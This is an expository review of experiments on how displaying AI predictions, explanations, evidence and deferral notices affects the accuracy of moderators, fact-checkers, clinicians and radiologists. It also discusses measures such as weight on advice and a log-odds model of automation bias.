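Experiments with content moderators and fact-checkers are harder to interpret than experiments with clinicians. No test can show whether a post is hateful in the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a tumour, so researchers often treat the majority view of a set of annotators as the truth. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of chatbot conversations that people had rated for toxicity. The largest demographic group of raters, Asian millennial women with a college degree, matched the overall majority on only 85% of the conversations. If a moderator from this group switches to the majority answer after seeing the prediction of a model trained on majority labels, the change counts as a correction, even if she had a good reason to disagree.

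A written policy leaves less room for disagreement. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a platform's policy determines one right answer for each post. But it scores professional moderators against labels from crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks), even though platforms treat the professionals' decisions as the truth.

Crowdworkers are also the participants in most of the experiments. They have little training in the policy, and earlier research cited by Calabrese and colleagues found that they often change their minds about whether a post is toxic without seeing anything new. A switching rate measured by asking them twice would include some of these random changes. These experiments are therefore a better guide to which display works best than to how often a trained moderator would follow a model.

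Moderation is also much faster than diagnosis. The professional moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post, so a display that improves their accuracy may still slow them down too much to be practical.

### An experiment with working moderators

Only one of the experiments described here tested working moderators. Calabrese and colleagues recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, and each judged 2,400 posts. For a third of the posts, they saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw highlighted words with tags such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". Both displays implied that the post violated the policy, which was false for 10% of posts. Another 10% did violate it but came with a wrong explanation.

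The highlights saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, while showing the policy rule saved no time. Neither display significantly changed their accuracy, even on posts that the display wrongly presented as violations. The moderators made about 2,000 judgments of such posts with each display, so an effect as large as those in the clinical experiments would almost certainly have shown up.

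This result is encouraging about automation bias among professionals, but it may not carry over to deferred posts. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the policy rule only when in doubt, and another 12% said they had ignored it. A rejector would send them mostly posts that leave them in doubt. The researchers also took the explanations from an annotated dataset and added the errors themselves, because the best available model was too inaccurate. Errors from a real model might be more or less convincing than these.

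### Rules for where the model may act

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that people reviewing a model's output case by case can't keep up with the volume of comments. Letting the model act on every comment doesn't work either. When the researchers let a version of their model report comments on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

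Under *conditional delegation*, people decide in advance where the model may act. A moderator searches past comments for a keyword, checks how the model labelled them, and adds the word to a list $K$ if the labels look reliable. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a word in $K$ and the model predicts that it is toxic. In effect, the moderator writes a rejector by hand. Keywords can be ordinary words such as "you", which worked well on Wikipedia comments because the model usually distinguished personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

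Lai and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers write at least ten rules each, and measured the precision of each person's list:

$$\text{precision}(K)=P(\text{toxic}\mid \text{contains a word in }K,\ \text{model predicts toxic}).$$

These rules made the model's reports more precise, both on Wikipedia comments, which it had been trained on, and on new comments from Reddit. Many Reddit moderators already use keyword rules that report every comment containing a listed word. The model with the first set of rules outperformed keyword rules on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, because the model was much less accurate there.

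Conditional delegation keeps the model's label out of individual decisions, but the model can still influence the people who write the rules. When writing rules for Reddit comments, more than half of the participants who saw the model's output chose a common swear word that is a poor sign of toxicity there, compared with at most 30% of those who worked without the model. A platform that sends comments not covered by any rule to moderators must again decide whether to show the model's prediction.

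### Labels and explanations

A displayed label can help people when they and the model make different mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's label and confidence score 89%. Doing better together than either people or the model alone is called *complementarity*.

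Explanations did not increase this gain. Participants who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88% on the beer reviews. On beer reviews and test questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, much as written explanations did in the skin-lesion experiment. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those errors and so learned to rely on the AI less.

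Another display highlighted words supporting both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often with this display, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Making an expert more sceptical on deferred cases helps only if the expert can then find the right answer.

The explanations above all came with a label, but *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested written explanations without one. Its 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts, including 20 that a toxicity classifier had got wrong, which resemble the cases a good rejector would defer. Some participants read a short note on the stereotype that a post implied, or on why it was harmless. Notes by experts raised accuracy on the ten hard toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points. Notes by a language model, which were wrong for four of these posts, raised it by 2.4 points. One of the wrong notes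 described a toxic post as harmless, and 39.8% of the people who read it judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no note. So a wrong explanation can mislead people even without a label.

Guo and colleagues compared a bare label directly with short findings about the text, which they call signals. They trained a language model to pick out signals that add something to a recommendation $Z$ that the decision-maker already has. If accuracy is the goal, the value of a set of signals $S$ is

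$$V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(Y=y\mid S,Z)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(Y=y\mid Z)\Big],$$

the amount by which the signals would raise the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker. A signal that only repeats what $Z$ already implies has no value.

In a preregistered experiment, 232 crowdworkers judged whether the last reply in each of 28 chatbot conversations was toxic. They always saw the conversation and a label from the group of women described above, which served as $Z$. Each participant judged seven conversations under each of four conditions:

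| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| A model's "Toxic" or "Not Toxic" label | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Signals that predict toxicity in general | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Signals chosen to add to the group's label | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The signals that supplemented the group's label clearly helped, and the model's label did not. By the switching identity, a change near zero could mean that participants ignored the model's label or that the model was also near 50% on these conversations, so the result doesn't show that the label misled anyone. At baseline, participants did no better than chance, even though they could see the group's label, which was right 85% of the time in the full dataset. Either the 28 conversations were unusual or participants disregarded the group's label.

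A reader could easily guess the verdict from the successful signals, which included "promotes violence" and "offers safe alternative", each with an excerpt and a sentence of explanation. So although the experiment shows that well-chosen signals can be more useful than a label, it doesn't show that they leave people's judgment more independent.

### Verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

In fact-checking, it is easier to separate evidence from a verdict, because a system can show the documents it found without showing its conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers difficult claims based on Wikipedia. Some participants saw ten retrieved passages, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, which was right 78% of the time. Overall accuracy was 73% with the passages, 74% with the explanation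 and 59% with no help.

These claims were not deferred cases, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of comparison in a system that defers. An AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. For each one, it searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. They deferred the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and unaided crowdworkers were right on 67.3%.

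Separate groups of crowdworkers then judged the deferred sentences with nine different displays. The table compares the results from the most informative of these with the results for the Wikipedia claims.

| Task | Display | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia claims | Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Wikipedia claims | Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
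| Deferred sentences | Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Deferred sentences | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Deferred sentences | Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the display's overall accuracy of 69.8%. In both experiments, showing people evidence without a verdict helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding a verdict and reasons helped them more when the AI was right but hurt them substantially when it was wrong.

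The switching identity puts these results on a common scale. On the deferred sentences, the full display had the same effect as if people had switched to the AI's answer in 51% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. When people saw only the quotations, the figures were 28% and about zero. Evidence therefore made people more discerning, which neither warnings nor explanations reliably did in the clinical experiments.

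As in the skin-lesion experiment, the better display depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people responded the same way at any error rate, the verdict with reasons would give higher accuracy on the Wikipedia claims as long as the AI was wrong less than 30% of the time. For the deferred sentences, the threshold is about 26%, but the AI was wrong on 39.5% of them, and overall accuracy was higher with quotations (73.3%) than with the full display (69.8%).

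Other ways of reducing reliance on the verdict were less successful. Jain and colleagues showed one group a complete argument for each answer. People no longer followed the AI's errors, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, perhaps because they had so much to read. Si and colleagues found that opposing explanations reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate with them than with the passages. A bonus for accuracy did not stop participants from following wrong verdicts.

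Evidence helped less as crowdworkers gained experience. In a later round, when many had practised the task, their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit on the deferred sentences, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the system's best result. The system reached 91.3% accuracy when it deferred to a majority vote of people who saw the evidence, compared with 89.3% when it deferred to unaided people in the first round and 90.3% when it deferred to practised people without help.

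Reading evidence also takes time. Participants spent 2.53 minutes on each Wikipedia claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with ChatGPT's explanation. People may skip evidence if they have to go looking for it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants opened a linked source only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 crowdworkers could open the evidence on the same screen and rated it the most useful information they had. They always saw the AI's verdict too, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged the evidence alone.

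In fact-checking, showing people only quoted evidence preserves independent judgment better than showing them a verdict with reasons. Its advantage over showing only a verdict is less certain. On deferred sentences, people who saw only the AI's verdict did somewhat worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between people who saw only the verdict and people who saw only quotations. Showing evidence alone is also hard to transfer to other work. A fact-checking system can find documents that the expert hasn't seen, but a moderator already has the post and a radiologist already has the film. A model can highlight a phrase or mark a shadow, but this suggests what the model concluded.

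## What the expert is told when a case is deferred

Even when a system has no separate evidence to offer, its designer can choose what to disclose about the model. The expert can learn that the model deferred, what the model would have predicted, both, or neither. For a deferred film in the X-ray service, the radiologist might see:

- nothing but the film
- "The model deferred"
- "The model predicts pneumothorax"
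- "The model deferred, but predicts pneumothorax"

A deferral notice suggests that a film is hard but, unlike a prediction, doesn't suggest an answer. A radiologist who sees only the prediction can't tell a deferred film from one on which the model is reliable, and may trust the prediction as much as the model's correct predictions on easy films. A hospital could accidentally show only the prediction by leaving the software's labels switched on for every film in the queue.

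### Four displays for a wildlife photograph

Bondi and colleagues compared all four displays using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat often sets off these cameras, and about seven in ten photographs contain no animal. The model scored each photograph for how likely it was to show an animal, and the researchers chose an interval of scores that deferred about 1% of photographs. They estimated that this would cut human work from 302 hours a month to at most three.

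They recruited 198 people online and trained them on ten photographs with the model's output, which was right for nine of the ten. Each person then judged whether there was an animal in each of 80 further photographs. The model had deferred all 80, but the participants didn't know this. They saw 20 photographs with each display, and the researchers varied which photographs went with which display. Accuracy was as follows:

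| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report for pairs of displays. On average, showing the notice raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant. People who saw both messages did about as well as people who saw neither.

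The notice also helped people when the prediction was wrong. On photographs the model had misclassified, people were right 41.9% of the time when they saw only the prediction. They were right about half the time with every other display, including the one that combined the prediction with the notice. People apparently discounted a prediction once they knew the system had not acted on it.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice helped because people realised the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but they did not analyse response times, which might have tested this. Each person saw the notice on half of the photographs, and may instead have assumed that the others were easy and taken less care with them. Some of the notice's apparent benefit would then come from carelessness on the unmarked photographs. A service that marks every case it sends to the expert might gain less, because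 the expert would have no unmarked cases for comparison.

### How often people followed the prediction

To measure the prediction's influence directly, Bondi and colleagues calculated a *conformity score* for each photograph:

$$c=P(\text{person agrees with model}\mid\text{prediction only})-P(\text{person agrees with model}\mid\text{neither message}).$$

The average score was 0.08, meaning that about eight more judgments in every hundred agreed with the model when people saw its prediction. The score was 0.116 when people had low confidence in their answers and 0.045 when they had high confidence. This is a bad sign for showing predictions on deferred cases, since the expert is often unsure about those cases too.

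The conformity score is lower than the switching rate because it counts all judgments, including those on which people would have agreed with the model anyway. In the published figures, people who didn't see the prediction disagreed with the model in 30.4% of judgments when it was right and 55.1% when it was wrong. Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Dividing each change by the corresponding share of disagreements gives switching rates of roughly 17% when the model was right and 16% when it was wrong.

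So people were about as likely to follow a wrong prediction as a right one, and wrong predictions did more damage because more of them conflicted with people's own answers. These participants switched much less often than the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment appeared to, but they were no better at choosing when to switch.

### The effect of a test set with 50% model accuracy

Bondi and colleagues selected the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. This let them measure the effects of right and wrong predictions equally well, but it understated the model's usual 57.7% accuracy on deferred photographs.

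The average effect of showing a prediction depends on this percentage. If the model is right on a share $p$ of deferred photographs, and people respond to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta(p)=5.1\,p-8.7\,(1-p).$$

At the experiment's 50%, this is a loss of 1.8 points. At 57.7%, the loss is 0.7 points, and the break-even point is about 63%. These results are calculated from the published figures, and nobody has tested them on a natural sample of deferred photographs. An experiment of this size also could not reliably detect a loss of 0.7 points.

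The benefit of the notice depends less on the mix of photographs, because it did not differ significantly between those the model got right and those it got wrong. The experiment therefore gives better support for telling people that the model deferred than for hiding its prediction. If the model were right on 70% of deferred cases, the same formula would give a gain of about one point from showing the prediction without a notice. Deferring those cases could still be worthwhile if the expert were right on more than 70% of them.

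Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but the two messages interacted somewhat differently than for the other participants.

### A deferral notice for one diagnosis out of three

Doctors often have to answer several questions about the same patient, and a model may be reliable on only some of them. In their 2025 study of selective prediction, Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when a system defers on one question and answers the rest. As in their 2023 experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. The model scored each condition from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely"). The clinicians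 gave their own estimates and then decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

The 259 participants, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine, each assessed nine patients. They assessed the first three before hearing anything about a model, so those judgments were unaided. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see some predictions replaced by the words "the model defers to you". Three of the six patients had at least one prediction hidden from the second group.

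The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They chose 28 of 135, and the model was right on only about 10% of these. No real system could identify its own errors so well. The advantage is that any remaining harm must come from how clinicians responded to the notice, not from the system showing wrong predictions.

The table gives the results for the 28 selected predictions. A false positive is a treatment or diagnosis for a condition the patient did not have, and a false negative is a missed treatment or diagnosis.

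| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Diagnosis** accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| False negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered five of these points, and the remaining gap of seven was not statistically significant. The clinicians stopped giving the extra unnecessary treatments that the wrong predictions had led to. But they still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a significant difference.

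The false negatives suggest that clinicians responded to "the model defers to you" much as they would have responded to "unlikely". When a patient had heart failure, the withheld score was usually a false "unlikely". Clinicians who saw such scores missed 41% of needed treatments, and those who saw the notice missed 42%.

They did so even though the researchers had explained what the notice meant. Before continuing, everyone in this group had to choose the correct interpretation from three options. The correct option stated that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that the clinician should assess the patient independently. Clinicians who passed this check may still not have kept the explanation in mind while reading a case. Jabbour and colleagues think more training might help.

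They suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the model had found no sign of the condition, or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure might treat the pneumonia and look no further.

Prior experience with clinical decision support tools may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, the false-negative rate for treatment rose from 30% without AI to 43% with the notice. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose only from 35% to 37%, and their accuracy was the same as without AI. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and many decision support tools are simple alerts that don't use AI. The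 larger share of physicians does not seem to explain the difference, because false negatives rose about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

### How strong is the evidence for missed treatments?

Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and withholding the predictions worked well on this measure. Accuracy was 62%, almost the same as the 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The evidence that the notice causes clinicians to miss things therefore comes mainly from their treatment decisions, which matter more to patients but were not the main outcome.

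Another weakness is that the three unaided cases always came first. Clinicians may have missed more treatments in the later cases because they became tired or less inclined to treat as the survey went on. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, which is consistent with an order effect. However, on the predictions that the researchers did not select, missed treatments fell slightly in both groups during the same later cases. Correct predictions could have hidden an order effect there, so one remains possible.

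Comparing the two groups with each other avoids the problem, because both saw their AI-assisted cases at the same stage. The group with the notice was more accurate (55% versus 50%) and gave fewer unnecessary treatments (41% versus 55%), but missed just as many necessary ones. Jabbour and colleagues report significance tests only for comparisons with the unaided cases, so it is unclear how much of the five-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

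They also disclose that a fault in the survey led some participants to assess the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it, when they might have remembered their earlier answer. Leaving out the repeated cases did not change the results. They also excluded 13 people who had completed the survey unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

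Despite the missed treatments, selective prediction was probably the best of the three arrangements. On the 107 predictions that both groups saw, which were 91% accurate, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the group with selective prediction. Weighting these results with those for the 28 selected predictions gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with selective prediction. A real system would withhold some good predictions and show some bad ones, so the advantage of selective prediction would be smaller. A hospital might still reject selective prediction if missed treatments did much more harm than unnecessary ones, which Jabbour and colleagues think may be true of acute respiratory failure.

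### Why the notice had different effects

People in Bondi and colleagues' study were more accurate with a deferral notice than with no message, but the clinicians were, if anything, less accurate with one. The most likely reason is the number of questions in each task. People looking at a wildlife photograph had one question to answer, and the notice gave no hint of the answer. The clinicians saw the notice beside scores for other conditions, so they could easily mistake it for a negative result.

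If this is right, a hospital could avoid the contrast by hiding all three scores whenever the model defers on one. But clinicians would then lose accurate predictions too. In the 23 cases that contained a selected prediction, 41 of the 69 predictions were mostly accurate. Clearer wording might avoid this loss. The software could replace the missing score with a reminder that the clinician still needs to assess the patient for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, so we don't know whether another would work.

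The participants also differed. The people judging photographs were amateurs doing a tedious task, and they could do better by looking harder. Clinicians already had reason to be careful, and paying more attention may not help when the evidence is ambiguous. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they were no more accurate.

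The two baselines also differed. The clinicians gave their unaided answers before they knew about the model. The people judging photographs without a message knew that a model existed and had seen its messages on other photographs. They might have scored higher than 58.4% in a survey that never mentioned AI, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the notice.

Both experiments imply that $M(\varnothing)$ is the wrong quantity for training a learning-to-defer system, even if the system never shows a prediction on deferred cases. The designer needs the expert's accuracy with the notice, which was higher than the baseline in one experiment and possibly lower in the other. To measure it, the designer has to show experts the actual notice in the layout the hospital will use.

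### Withholding predictions that would mislead

Jabbour and colleagues withheld predictions because they were wrong. But a prediction, right or wrong, matters only if it changes the expert's answer. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, therefore looked for predictions that would change clinicians' answers for the worse.

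Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament in MRI scans of 200 knees, with and without AI. Accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made with AI. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate, for different AI outputs, the probabilities that the AI would correct a clinician and that it would mislead one, which correspond to the two terms of the switching identity. They found a range of outputs that were especially likely to mislead, and proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when its output fell in this range.

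They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but the effect on accuracy would be small. Clinicians made mistakes in 3.6% of readings with AI, and automation bias accounted for about 1.6 points of this. Removing 41.7% of the mistakes due to automation bias would raise accuracy by about 0.7 points, to 97.1%. Even this gain assumes that hiding the diagnoses would not lose any of the AI's corrections, which far outnumbered the correct answers it had spoiled.

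Wang and colleagues did not test the strategy on clinicians, and Jabbour and colleagues describe their evaluation as a simulation. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) add that the study did not measure how hiding predictions would affect the combined performance of clinicians and AI.

Brown and colleagues also tested this in a simulation, using emergency department records from two hospitals. They trained a second model to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain. Their simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about certain high-risk patients, such as the elderly, and accepted 20% of warnings about others. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. When the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than the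 clinicians achieved alone. But under these rules a hidden prediction could not affect a decision, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians' trust and thinking might change.

### Effects on later predictions

Withholding some predictions can also change how people respond to the ones they do see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, where 455 members of the public made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group got advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two. The researchers picked these two at random, although participants had read that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial.

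On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a different option from the one the participant had chosen, so accepting its advice meant switching. Among the people who rated their own financial skills most highly, 38.2% switched if the AI had always given advice and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of abstaining therefore depended on how skilled people believed they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict who would respond this way.

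Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to reduced mental effort, because self-rated experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. These participants did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort explained only 2.3 points of the 15.1-point increase. Abstention seems to have prevented acceptance from declining rather than raised it above its starting level. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave advice, but did not fall when it sometimes abstained.

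The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could not hurt. With a real model, experts who switched more often would also follow more of the wrong predictions that the system failed to withhold. This matters most for a system like the one Jabbour and colleagues tested, in which experts see predictions on many of the questions they decide. Experts who see only deferred cases, and never a prediction, have no later advice to accept. However, Pesenti and colleagues found that a lopsided mix of deferred cases can itself make people less accurate on the more common class.

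## How experts weigh a displayed prediction against their own judgment

A switching rate counts only changed answers. If a radiologist is 80% sure of a pneumothorax before seeing the AI's prediction and 60% sure after, the answer stays the same even though the prediction has lowered the radiologist's confidence. To describe such effects, researchers need a model of how experts combine a prediction with what they already believe. A good model should also explain why some researchers conclude that experts rely on AI too much and others that they rely on it too little.

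### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for a numerical estimate, show them an adviser's estimate and then ask for a final one. The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}.$$

The weight an expert gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their initial estimate toward it, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it. A radiologist who goes from 40% to 65% after seeing a model's prediction of an 80% chance of pneumothorax has moved 25 of the 40 points toward the prediction, a weight of about 0.63.

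On average, people move less than halfway from their own estimate towards the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight given to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would take a weight of 0.5, so people tend to favour their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Experts may do this more than laypeople. Rebholz (2023) found that experts gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

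The measure requires an initial estimate because, without one, a final answer close to the model's may reflect either a large change of mind or prior agreement, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains. It is also unstable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. A radiologist who goes from 79% to 82% after seeing 80% gets a weight of 3. Analysts often discard such cases and trim extreme weights. One summary in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, leaves out cases where the gap between the initial estimate and the advice is less than five units, and limits all weights to between 0 and 1. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose estimating the weights by regression instead.

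An average weight can also hide how people respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and distinguished between declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies declining was more common. If radiologists have an average weight of 0.4, they may all have moved 40% of the way to the model's figure, which would leave many diagnoses unchanged. Or 40% of them may have adopted the figure outright while the rest declined it, which would give a switching rate of 40% wherever they had disagreed with the model. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI* (2021) avoids this ambiguity by reporting how often people changed their answers separately from how far they moved.

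Weight on advice has a deeper problem when the estimates are probabilities, because the correct final estimate may lie outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist and a model with independent evidence each arrive at 80%. Together, their evidence supports a probability of 94%, but the weight on advice is undefined because the advice equals the initial estimate. If the model had given 85%, the correct final estimate would be 96%. The weight would be 3.2, and an analyst who trims the values would record it as 1.

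### The log-odds model

Evidence is easier to combine on the scale of odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In 1980, the economist David Grether added weights to this rule to describe how people depart from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply his model to radiologists who see an AI prediction:

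$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\log\frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)}+d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's unaided probability that the disease is present, $s$ is the displayed prediction, and $p$ is the aided probability. The weight on the model's evidence is $b$, and the weight on the radiologist's own is $d$. An ideal radiologist has $b=d=1$, as long as the likelihood ratio reflects only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows.

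Agarwal and colleagues define *automation bias* as $b>d$ and *automation neglect* as $b<d$. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one. It compares two weights, and it doesn't depend on whether the radiologist skipped checks or repeated an error.

Suppose the radiologist's own probability is 0.80 and the model's prediction is evidence of 4 to 1 against the disease:

| Reader | $b$ | $d$ | Aided probability |
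|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Automation neglect | 0.3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Automation bias | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

The two pieces of evidence cancel out for an ideal reader, but a reader with automation neglect treats evidence of 4 to 1 as if it were only 1.5 to 1.

A radiologist with $d=1$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing predictions can't make this radiologist's decisions worse on average, because an ideal reader would also make every change the radiologist makes. A radiologist with $b>1$ can overshoot. If the evidence is 3 to 1 against the disease, an ideal reader who started at a probability of 0.80 would end at 0.57 and keep the diagnosis. With $b=1.5$, the radiologist would end at 0.43 and drop it.

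The probability on the screen combines the model's evidence about the patient with how common the disease is. If 15% of patients have the disease, a well-calibrated prediction of 30% is evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, even though the patient probably doesn't have it.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read X-rays remotely for US hospitals. The study used chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results, and whether they saw predictions from a model trained on the CheXpert X-rays. The model used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each finding. Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy and looked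 at 50 X-rays with its predictions.

For each finding, the radiologists reported a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The experiment had three designs:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Readings |
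|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Each patient once, in one of the four conditions |
| 33 | 60 | Each patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Each patient without predictions, then again with them |

Reading each patient only once rules out memory effects, but it can't show how the same radiologist would have read the same film in another condition. The 33 radiologists who read every film four times might have remembered earlier predictions, so the researchers separated the readings by a *washout period* of at least two weeks. This seems to have worked, because their estimates moved towards a prediction they saw in the current session but not towards one from an earlier session. The 35 radiologists who started without predictions had none to remember, but for them the effect of the prediction is mixed up with the effect of a second look.

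Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used a *diagnostic standard* set by a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai, who read every film with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel.

By this standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the model's prediction and a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate still. But when the researchers used the average of the other participants' unaided readings as the standard, the model outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists.

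### The average effect of showing predictions

Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the model's by about 18%, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate. Without predictions or clinical history, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the diagnostic standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Showing predictions increased this distance by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, so the radiologists could use extra information. Predictions also slowed them down by about 4%.

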